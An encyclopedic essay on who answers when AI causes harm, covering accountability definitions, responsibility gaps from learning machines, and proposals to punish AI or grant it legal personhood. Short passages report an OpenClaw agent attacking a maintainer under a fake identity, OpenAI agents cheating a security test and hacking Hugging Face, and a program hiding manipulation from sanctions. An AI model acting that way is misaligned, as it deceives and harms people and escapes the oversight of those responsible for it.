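# Accountability for harm done by AI: does it require someone to punish, or only design decisions that can be traced?

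## What it means to hold someone accountable

Accountability for harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer when an AI system injures someone, to whom they must answer, and what can happen to them. The subject draws on moral philosophy, the law of injuries and defective products, and the work of crash investigators. The central difficulty is that the people who built or used the system often did not choose the act that caused the harm and could not have predicted it in detail. Writers disagree about whether accountability in such cases requires someone to punish, or only that the harm can be traced to the design decisions that made it likely.

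On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, and standing passengers fell. Loštšin (2026) reported in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* that the robot left before the police arrived. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured. It added, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), that leaving the scene of an accident may be an offence. It is less clear who would have committed that offence when it was a robot that left.

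### An actor, a forum and a possible consequence

Much recent writing on AI accountability starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed for public bodies in the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he narrowed it to a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

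Each part of the definition excludes something that people often call accountability. Publishing data for anyone to see is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability rather than accountability itself, because no particular forum has to examine the data. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi hold in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that an actor answerable only to itself is not accountable. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds to the definition the standards by which the forum judges. Under this framework, the accountability relation is absent if any of five elements (actor, forum, standards, process, implications) is missing.

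Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same structure in Magna Carta, the charter English barons obtained from their king in 1215. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by armed force.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens reports that some would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough, but he requires that a consequence be possible, even if it is never imposed. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot penalise anyone but still obtain redress for people. His examples of consequences include fines, criminal penalties, civil remedies, a minister's resignation and the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.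 Yet Kun also describes reward and punishment only as tools for steering future conduct, and adds a stage after the sanction in which the developer updates the AI. Even this stricter version requires a consequence that can fall on somebody, but not a culprit who deserves to suffer.

### Causing a harm, owing reasons for it, deserving a sanction

Moral philosophers use "accountability" more narrowly, as one of several kinds of responsibility. The simplest kind is causal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but are not necessarily to blame for it.

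The American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two further kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's values. As Levy summarizes Watson's view in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is accountable for an act when others can fairly sanction them for it. Much as Bovens did, Watson also included a second party, describing responsibility as a relation in which someone is responsible to others for something. *Holding others responsible* takes this remark as a starting point.

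David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added answerability. People are answerable for an act when others may assess the reasons they take to justify it. They are accountable when others may sanction them, if only by expressing resentment, for flouting a demand that defines their relationship. Shoemaker illustrates the difference with two versions of a marriage. In one, George gives Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary despite her hints, and she is privately disappointed. In the other, she discovers he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him.

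Smith (2012) disagrees in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, arguing that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. Suppose Martha finally loses her temper over the carnations. George is the same man doing the same thing, so her anger cannot have changed the kind of responsibility he has. Smith holds that the harshness of a fitting response depends largely on how serious the failing was.

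If Shoemaker is right, an AI developer might owe reasons for a harm without being open to any sanction for it. That is close to what people want if they would settle for traceable decisions. If Smith is right, and we can sensibly demand a justification from someone, that person is already open to blame. Smith allows that legal punishment may have further conditions, so the dispute does not decide what a court may do.

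A delivery robot can cause an injury, but most philosophers deny that present computers are moral agents in the sense of being morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). For people, the same entry lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to choose. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems called for but no one meets these conditions.

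Bovens's relation is broader, because a forum can demand an explanation from a company and make it pay without deciding that the company deserves blame. Novelli and colleagues give the example of strict liability, under which a party is legally responsible for a harm even if it took reasonable care.

### Three answers and four purposes

Asking whether accountability needs someone to punish combines three things: a party that bears the consequence, an explanation of what went wrong, and the consequence itself. These can occur separately, as they did in Tallinn, where Starship Technologies operated the robot. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an incident database entry from The Machine Record, reports that the company attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals.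 The company also rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This explanation and first repair did not depend on a conviction, but they do not pay a passenger's medical bills. The company also disputed that the robot had fled, citing telemetry that placed it at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Because that evidence comes from the party under question, there is reason to want a forum with the power to demand records and check them.

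Three answers are worth testing. The first is that accountability needs a punishable agent, meaning a person, a company or, on some views, a machine that others can fairly blame and that a sanction can affect. The second is that it needs only traceability, meaning that someone can use records to follow the harm back to the decisions that made it likely and the people who took them. The third is that it needs neither, because the law can name a party in advance and make that party pay.

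Bovens's definition raises a problem for each of the last two. A perfect record that no one has to act on is only transparency, so to count as accountability, traceability also needs a forum that can order a repair. A party that pays automatically bears a consequence but may never have to explain anything. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the encyclopedia's entry on computing describes, objected to liability on similar grounds. Once a court has found someone to pay, no one else has to answer for the harm, whereas accountability in her sense extends to everyone who contributed. These objections rest on definitions and don't show which arrangement protects people better.

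All three answers assume that there is someone to hold accountable. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that sometimes there isn't. It examines an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little human involvement. One OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after its proposed change to the code was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The paper concludes that no amount of effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement persists, but it accepts that people can change the arrangement. A law requiring every agent to have a registered, solvent operator would be one such change.

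Which answer looks best depends partly on what accountability is for. When AI injures someone, it can serve four purposes:

- compensating the victim;
- deterring carelessness, by giving those who build and run such systems a reason to take more care;
- expressing blame, which tells the victim and everyone else that what happened was a wrong and not just bad luck;
- learning from the failure, so that it does not happen again.

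Bovens, writing about government, treats learning as a prominent purpose of accountability, and says a public process also teaches others in similar positions what works and what doesn't. He adds catharsis as another purpose, because a hearing after a disaster lets victims voice their grievances and lets those responsible explain or excuse themselves.

A penalty can both deter and express blame, so the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, thought that deciding who is responsible meant only finding where a reward or punishment would change future conduct. R. Jay Wallace objected that such views leave out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular agent for a past wrong. For example, a payment from a blameless company may be an effective deterrent without expressing blame.

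The purposes can also conflict. The encyclopedia's entry on computing notes that the prospect of punishment may lead a robotics company to prevent accidents, or to look for ways to shift the blame. Bovens warns similarly that in public bodies, too much emphasis on rooting out corruption can lead to a proceduralism that makes an organisation worse at reflecting on its own work.

### The legal and technical terms

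Criminal liability allows the state to punish an offender, for instance with a fine or imprisonment. Prosecutors bring the case and, for most serious offences, have to prove a guilty state of mind. Civil liability means owing the injured person a remedy, usually money, and the standard of proof is lower. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a civil case in which a woman in Tempe has sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant.

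Civil liability does not always require fault. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so the injured person has to show what a careful party would have done differently. Under strict liability, a party owes compensation for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Under product liability, makers and sellers are liable for harm that a defective product causes. The defect may be a fault in one unit, such as a cracked axle, or a design defect, which every unit shares. Design defects matter most for software because every copy is the same.

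Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. Punitive damages are extra money a court awards to punish and deter.

Much of the evidence about AI and physical injury comes from cars, where the distinction between driver assistance and automated driving has large legal effects. Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates but needs a human's constant attention, while automated driving does the whole driving task. The operator is the human in the vehicle who is expected to watch an automated system and take over, and is therefore the nearest person to blame. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use.

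### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

In an invented case, a developer sells delivery robots to a grocery chain, the deployer. The robot's software estimates how likely it is that a shape ahead is a person, and the robot stops if the estimate passes a threshold. In March, the developer's engineers raise the threshold from 50 to 70 per cent because the robots keep stopping for shadows and rubbish bins. A manager approves the change after a week of tests, all in daylight. At dusk one day in October, a robot's software rates a woman crossing a side street 62 per cent likely to be a person, so the robot doesn't stop. It knocks her down and breaks her hip, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $40,000.

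If accountability requires someone who can be punished, we have to find someone at fault. The engineers followed the company's procedure. The manager relied on tests that the robot had passed. An employee of the grocery chain was supervising ten robots on one screen and was looking at a different robot. Perhaps none of them was careless enough to blame. In that case, either no one is accountable or the developer, as a company, has to count as the culprit. But if a document showed that the manager had read two reports of near misses at dusk before approving the change, the manager would be to blame, and a court might add punitive damages.

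If accountability requires only traceability, the manager's state of mind matters much less. An investigator reads the log, sees 62 against a threshold of 70, works out that the robot would have stopped under the old setting, and then finds the week of daylight tests. The remedy is a lower threshold in poor light, and tests at dusk before any further change, for every robot in the fleet. The woman gets a full explanation but no money. If the robot had overwritten its log after a day, she might not have got the explanation either.

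If a named party must pay, the woman only has to prove that the robot hit her to collect $40,000 from, say, the grocery chain. Neither the near-miss reports nor a missing log affects the sum. She goes unpaid only if the chain has no insurance and is too poor to pay what a court awards. But this rule doesn't require anyone to find out about the threshold. Only the developer, not the chain, can change the threshold, and whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether the chain can recover the money from the developer.

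## The argument that learning machines leave no one to blame

In the invented case of the delivery robot, engineers raised the threshold and a manager approved the change, so there were at least people to question. Suppose instead that the robot adjusts its own threshold. The developer has programmed it to learn from each trip, and after a summer of needless stops for shadows and rubbish bins, it has raised the threshold from 50 to 70 per cent. In October it hits the same woman. Nobody chose the new threshold, and nobody at the developer or the grocery chain knew about it.

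The idea that learning machines open a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that blaming people for what such machines do would be unjust. Society could either give up the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which no one is responsible.

### Why a machine that learns escapes its maker

The argument has five steps:

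1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee what might happen.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that neither its maker nor its user controls.
3. So neither the maker nor the user can control or foresee the particular action that causes a harm.
4. The machine itself is not a proper target of blame.
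5. So for some harms there is no one whom it is fair to blame.

The opening premise combines two of the conditions that most accounts of responsibility share, control and knowledge. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) explains that some accounts of control require that the person intended the outcome, while others require that the act came from the person's own psychological mechanisms and that these respond to moral reasons. A person meets the knowledge condition if they should have known what might result, even if they did not.

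Philosophers disagree about when someone should have known. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance excuses a person unless it results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. George Sher holds that a person can be blamed without such an act. A developer who never thought about how the robot would behave at dusk might escape blame on Zimmerman's view but not on Sher's.

Matthias thought that responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so a user who switches it on takes over control and therefore responsibility. For example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

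No manual can describe in advance everything a learning machine will do. Matthias's examples include lifts that learn an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child. Such errors need not come from faulty programming, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

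Developers have less control over some machines than others. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test how it behaves. If it also learns in use, it may have changed since the last test. A robot that stops learning before it goes on sale therefore gives weaker support to Matthias's argument, because the developer can at least test the version it sells.

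Matthias also considered whether statistics could restore foresight. A manufacturer might know, for example, that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He argued that such a figure does not rule out an error, and so does not help to decide who is responsible when one occurs.

### Sparrow's war crime with no one to try

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom to charge when the aircraft does it.

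Sparrow held that the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. They may have disclosed that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

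Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that shells may land off target, and answers for it when they do. Sparrow thought the comparison with artillery might hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the choice without determining it. He also ruled out holding the machine responsible, arguing that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

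Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a while, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions. He also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, thought society could not do without learning machines.

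The argument's force depends largely on how strongly "autonomous" is meant. Sparrow used the word for a system whose actions stem from its own ends, and he left open whether any machine would qualify. A delivery robot that adjusts one number falls far short of that definition, and the comparison with artillery still seems apt for it.

### Four gaps, with different causes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four problems.

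| Gap | What is missing | Example | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Many contributors, and software that is opaque and changes with new data |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI | Opaque models, and companies that keep their workings secret |
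| Public accountability | Officials who explain their decisions to a public forum | Contractors who could not or would not explain errors in US states' welfare systems | Discretion that has moved from case workers to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are not her concern | Business and engineering culture, poor training, pressure from superiors |

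Even if Matthias's argument succeeds, it establishes only a gap in culpability. Suppose the self-adjusting robot kept a log of every change to its threshold. The developer could then tell the injured woman how the robot came to ignore a reading of 62 per cent. Although she would still have no one to blame, this explanation would close much of the gap in moral accountability.

The table also shows that learning is only one of several causes. Bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before AI, because so many people contribute to their actions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that a technical or legal fix alone will be enough. They want designers to make the whole system of people and machines respond to human reasons, an approach they call meaningful human control.

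### Does blame require control over the accident?

Some critics reject the premise that blame requires control. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car during the seizure, but they argue that the driver is still responsible, having known that a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chosen to drive. They also use Sparrow's own comparison against him, arguing that most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible for the deaths of the civilians the child killed.

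This reply still requires foresight, and Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. They think such gaps are rare because the kinds of accident are easy to list. Anyone who uses a self-driving car knows that it could hit a cyclist, even if nobody can say when or where. This seems too quick, because anyone can foresee that a moving machine may hurt somebody, and such general foresight does not distinguish a careless release from a careful one. They also name the user as the most obvious culprit, which is hard to accept when the user is a grocery chain that can neither see nor change the threshold.

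A gap in this sense means that no one is to blame, not that the person to blame is unknown. Someone who steps in chewing gum can't find the person who dropped it, but that person is still responsible. The same may be true of the OpenClaw agent whose operator can't be traced. If no one is to blame, registering operators would not change that. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the usual concept defective and proposes replacing it with epistemic responsibility gaps, which concern knowledge, and control misalignments.

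### Control over the risk

Other critics accept that responsibility requires control and deny that people lack it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives an exact and fairly demanding definition. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

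Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. By this definition, the commander does not control whether the weapon bombs a particular group, because in similar situations it would have bombed another group, or none. But the commander does control whether the weapon goes out and puts people at risk.

To show that this can be enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer with two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but is plainly responsible. Himmelreich acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because the killer means harm and the commander may not. In a second example, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. Himmelreich says that the leader has to answer for taking the risk but may not be to blame.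 Someone who controls a risk can therefore be questioned about it, and whether they deserve blame depends on how good their reasons for taking it were.

Programmers may have more control than Matthias allowed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a reply to Sparrow, points out that the programmer decides when and how a weapon learns from experience, and can predict its behaviour in general, even if not in each local situation. Likewise, although nobody chose the delivery robot's threshold of 70 per cent, somebody chose not to limit how far the robot could raise it. The developer could have stopped it from going above 55 per cent without a person's approval.

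### Blame for releasing the machine

If people control the risk, it seems natural to blame them for releasing the machine. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who releases a highly autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to anticipate or reduce the dangers. The vehicle injures bystanders. Königs argues that she is obviously to blame and that the vehicle's autonomy is no excuse. A responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in such gaps to say exactly when that happens.

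Matthias anticipated this reply. In a footnote he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts if it did not properly advertise the dangers, but he called this "a different point" and added that there might be no safer system to sell. He was right that it is different, because blaming a manufacturer for the release means blaming it for a decision made months earlier, on the evidence available then.

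A release is blameworthy because of a particular failure, such as skipping the tests at dusk or letting the robot change its threshold without limit, and not merely because the product is unpredictable. A new medicine may harm patients whom no one could have identified in advance, and doctors still prescribe it if the benefits are large enough.

It is less clear that this blame is in proportion to the harm. Suppose two developers each release a prototype after the same inadequate tests. One prototype breaks a woman's hip, and the other hurts no one because it never meets anyone at dusk. The developers made the same choice, so if blame depends on choices, they deserve the same amount, which may be far less than the injury seems to call for. If blame depends on results, one developer deserves more because of bad luck. Some philosophers accept that luck can make this difference, but they have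 to give up Matthias's starting point, that people are responsible only for what they control.

The mismatch shrinks when a developer releases a fleet. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, independently of the others, and the developer puts 5,000 on the streets. It should expect about five serious injuries a year, and the chance of none is below 1 per cent. A developer that knows these figures and still skips the tests at dusk is rather like Himmelreich's killer, because it can be almost certain that someone will be hurt without knowing who, though it does not intend the harm. Statistics of the kind Matthias dismissed are a good basis for judging the decision to release 5,000 robots, even though they cannot be used to predict what any one robot will do.

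### When the release was reasonable

Now suppose the developer did everything one could ask. It tested the robot at dusk, capped the threshold, told the grocery chain about the remaining limitations and found that the robots injured fewer people than human couriers do. One of the robots still knocks the woman down because of a rare combination of light and clothing. Königs's view and most of the replies above imply that nobody is to blame.

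This case best fits Himmelreich's definition of a gap, under which no one is responsible for what the machine did, although a person who did the same thing would have been. A courier who cycled into the woman would probably be to blame for not looking. If a robot hits her instead, she is still injured, but no one is to blame. Königs objects that the comparison is unclear, since we can also imagine a courier with a good excuse.

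Simpson and Müller, as summarized by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, do not find such cases troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. AI could meet the same test if its makers kept failures as rare as is technically feasible and minimised the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hard question of what reasonable care means for systems whose behaviour emerges in use and depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together. Makers of a new kind of robot may have no record of past failures and successes like the one bridge engineers learn from.

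Several philosophers think someone should answer for the harm even though no one is to blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever military robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Kiener (2022) rejects this version, under which the volunteer becomes liable to blame and punishment. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, he argues that people can instead make themselves answerable by a speech act, much as they give permission by consenting. They can do so even after the harm has happened. An obvious weakness is that a developer can decline to become answerable.

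Goetze accepts that the makers of an autonomous system may not be to blame for the harm it causes, but he holds that they are morally entangled with it. Because of the special connection between the system and their own agency, they have a duty to take responsibility, whether or not they volunteer. Goetze thinks that grounding this duty in moral norms people already recognise, if only vaguely, is less arbitrary than having a legislature or professional body assign it.

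Kiener's later *AI and Responsibility* goes further and finds an abundance of responsibility where others find a gap. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss this as bad luck, and the child's parents are entitled to an account from him. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. David Shoemaker says that the driver is not answerable, because on his account answerability requires that the harm reflect a person's judgement.

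If software replaces the driver, Kiener finds many people who may meet both conditions, including the engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers. The difficulty is then dealing with so many people in practice. On his account, each of them also has to do fairly little. "I did my best, but I failed" can be a sufficient answer when everyone already knows that the speaker was not at fault. The injured woman would get an explanation and perhaps an apology, but Kiener's argument does not by itself entitle her to $40,000.

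In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about whether responsibility depends on facts that blame has to fit or on our practices of holding one another responsible. On the second view, people can adapt those practices to machines, but on the first, doing so might only mean blaming people who do not deserve it.

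### What is lost when no one is to blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise perhaps the most practical worry, that developers will take less care if they can escape blame. Königs answers that this rests on a confusion, because responsibility gaps do not arise when people are careless. Careless developers can still be blamed, sued for damages and punished, so they still have reason to take care.

The answer works only if other people can recognise carelessness and act on it. Without an agreed standard of care, or a record of what the developer tested, they may be unable to tell a careless company from an unlucky one. A careless company may also be too powerful for blame to matter much. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), almost twenty years after his original paper, Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and people rich enough to ignore the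 rules.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that it is disrespectful to kill people when no one is responsible. He argues that an army can obey the rules against targeting civilians and using excessive force whether or not anyone can be blamed, and that it can show respect in other ways, above all by killing fewer civilians. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words, since Königs had already said that if gaps are bad by definition, he would deny that any exist.

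John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and every option does some wrong. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator might face such a choice. People can make the choice themselves and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else, who then carries the burden. Handing it to a machine may spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that no one is to blame for the result. This argument does not excuse a developer's ordinary shortcuts. Testing a delivery robot only in daylight is not a tragic choice, because another week of tests at dusk would have wronged nobody.

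## Whether an AI system can itself be punished

If a self-adjusting robot knocks a woman down and no person is to blame, one response is to punish the robot. Sparrow rejected this because he thought punishment required a capacity to suffer. Whether he was right depends on what punishment is for. Philosophers usually define legal punishment as a burden that an authority deliberately imposes on someone for an offence, in a way that expresses disapproval. They disagree about its purpose, and the main candidates (retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and condemnation) require very different things of the offender.

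### Repair that looks like punishment

Suppose a judge orders the developer to delete everything the robot has learned since it left the factory. The developer might have done this anyway to fix the robot. A repair responds to the risk of future harm, so it would have made sense before anyone was hurt, and it should extend to every robot with the same fault, including those that never hit anyone. If the robot already stops reliably for pedestrians, deleting its memory repairs nothing. Punishment responds to a past offence, so it should fall only on the offender, in proportion to the wrong, and it may be due even if the offender is no longer dangerous.

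Engineers sometimes talk about punishing a system during training, meaning that they give low scores to behaviour they don't want and an algorithm adjusts the system to make that behaviour rarer. This is closer to repair than to punishment, because nobody has to think that the system did wrong.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society for dealing with dangerous AI without punishing it. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them, much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. A city's chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner has to compensate anyone it harms. A dangerous system that no one controls is like a wolf, which people killed to remove a danger, without passing moral judgement on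 it. Farrar's example of something close to a wolf is a group of OpenAI agents that, while trying to cheat on a security test in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The comparison is loose, because those agents had an obvious owner.

### What each purpose requires of the offender

Retribution means giving wrongdoers what they deserve. It requires an offender who has something to lose and who was culpable, which usually means that the offender understood the act and could respond to reasons against it. A delivery robot that only maximizes a score meets neither requirement. It is harder to be sure about a language model that can explain why lying is wrong. Anthropic describes the moral status of its model Claude as "deeply uncertain", according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Even proof that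 a model could suffer would not show that it was culpable. Dogs can suffer, but few people think a dog that bites a child deserves criminal punishment.

It is also unclear what would count as the offender. If 5,000 robots run the same software and one hits a pedestrian, a court could punish that robot, the shared program or the whole fleet. By the trial, the developer may have retrained the program so thoroughly that little remains of the version that did the harm.

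Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, thinks such objections rest on a misconception. She argues that law is a social construct, so legislators can make an entity legally responsible whether or not it is a "real" agent. She also draws on cognitive science to argue that real agency does not exist, even in humans. She is right that a legislature can make almost anything liable, but a statute cannot make anyone deserve to suffer. If humans are not real agents either, that weakens the case for retribution against humans without justifying it against machines.

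Deterrence requires only that the offender register the threat, prefer to avoid the penalty and change its conduct accordingly. It need not feel anything. In 2024 Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor based a proposal on this, using the imagined case of a trading program that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. Nobody can meaningfully blame the program, but a sanction can still deter it, because it treats sanctions as costs, much as economists' models assume people do. If manipulation would earn the program $100,000, which it keeps even if caught, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, any fine above $500,000 makes manipulation unprofitable on average. Nerantzi and Sartor would keep such sanctions separate from criminal law, because the sanctions involve no blame.

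The fine can deter the program only if the designer made its objective take account of fines. Even then, the program could respond by hiding the manipulation better. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, defends a way of holding machines responsible but accepts that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. Destroying a valuable robot might make other owners more careful, but that penalty deters owners rather than robots, and a fine would do the same without wasting a robot.

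Incapacitation means preventing further harm, as a prison does by keeping an offender off the streets. It requires only that the offender is dangerous and that someone can stop it. Machines easily meet both conditions, as does a car with bad brakes. Because guilt is irrelevant, incapacitating a machine is hard to distinguish from a product recall. A company can switch off all the machines it controls overnight, but it cannot withdraw every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

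Condemnation is partly meant for the offender, who should understand and ideally accept it. A delivery robot can do neither. A language model could produce a convincing apology, but this would be poor evidence of remorse because the model learned from many human apologies. Condemnation is also meant for the victim and the public, who can hear it even if the machine doesn't understand it. In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch counted this as a possible benefit of convicting an AI. But a conviction might lead the injured woman to believe that the robot wronged her, when the real wrong may have been a manager's decision to test it only in daylight.

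### Wanting to punish a machine anyway

People may want to punish a machine even if it meets none of these conditions. In 2016 John Danaher, who later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, described a "retribution gap". He argued that when an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots cause more of the harm, people will more often find no proper target, because the robot is not culpable and its makers may not be either. Danaher thought this gap would be much harder to close than a gap in liability. An insurer can pay the woman's medical bills, but it can't take on someone else's guilt. He worried that people would find scapegoats or lose respect for the law, though he also saw an opportunity for those who want to give up retribution.

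In two studies published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 3,559 participants what they thought of legal personhood for AI systems and robots, compared with existing ways of assigning liability. The participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not attribute mental states to them or believe that the punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence. They were also unwilling to grant the machines assets or physical independence. Punishment would seem to require these, since a court cannot fine a robot that owns nothing or take away liberty it never had.

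These results support Danaher's claim that people can want to punish something even when they don't believe it is a suitable target. They also suggest that punishing robots would not close the gap, because the participants themselves doubted that it would deliver retribution. How much weight the desire to punish deserves is less clear. People also get angry with cars that won't start, and few people think the law should accommodate that anger. A survey cannot show whether someone injured by a robot would still want it punished after receiving an explanation, an apology and compensation.

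### Making an AI system a legal person

Some people propose making AI systems legally answerable without claiming that the systems deserve to suffer. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name. Companies are legal persons, so consciousness is evidently not required.

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that a trustee has to be able to pay for its mistakes, and Solum answered that an AI could be insured. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a long-term plan to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", a special legal status that would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament called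 for clarification that AI systems have no legal personality.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, revive the idea of personhood for AI systems that have no owner. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI might be sanctioned without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, which leaves nobody to sue if it then harms someone.

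Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent to a ship. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. Similarly, a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

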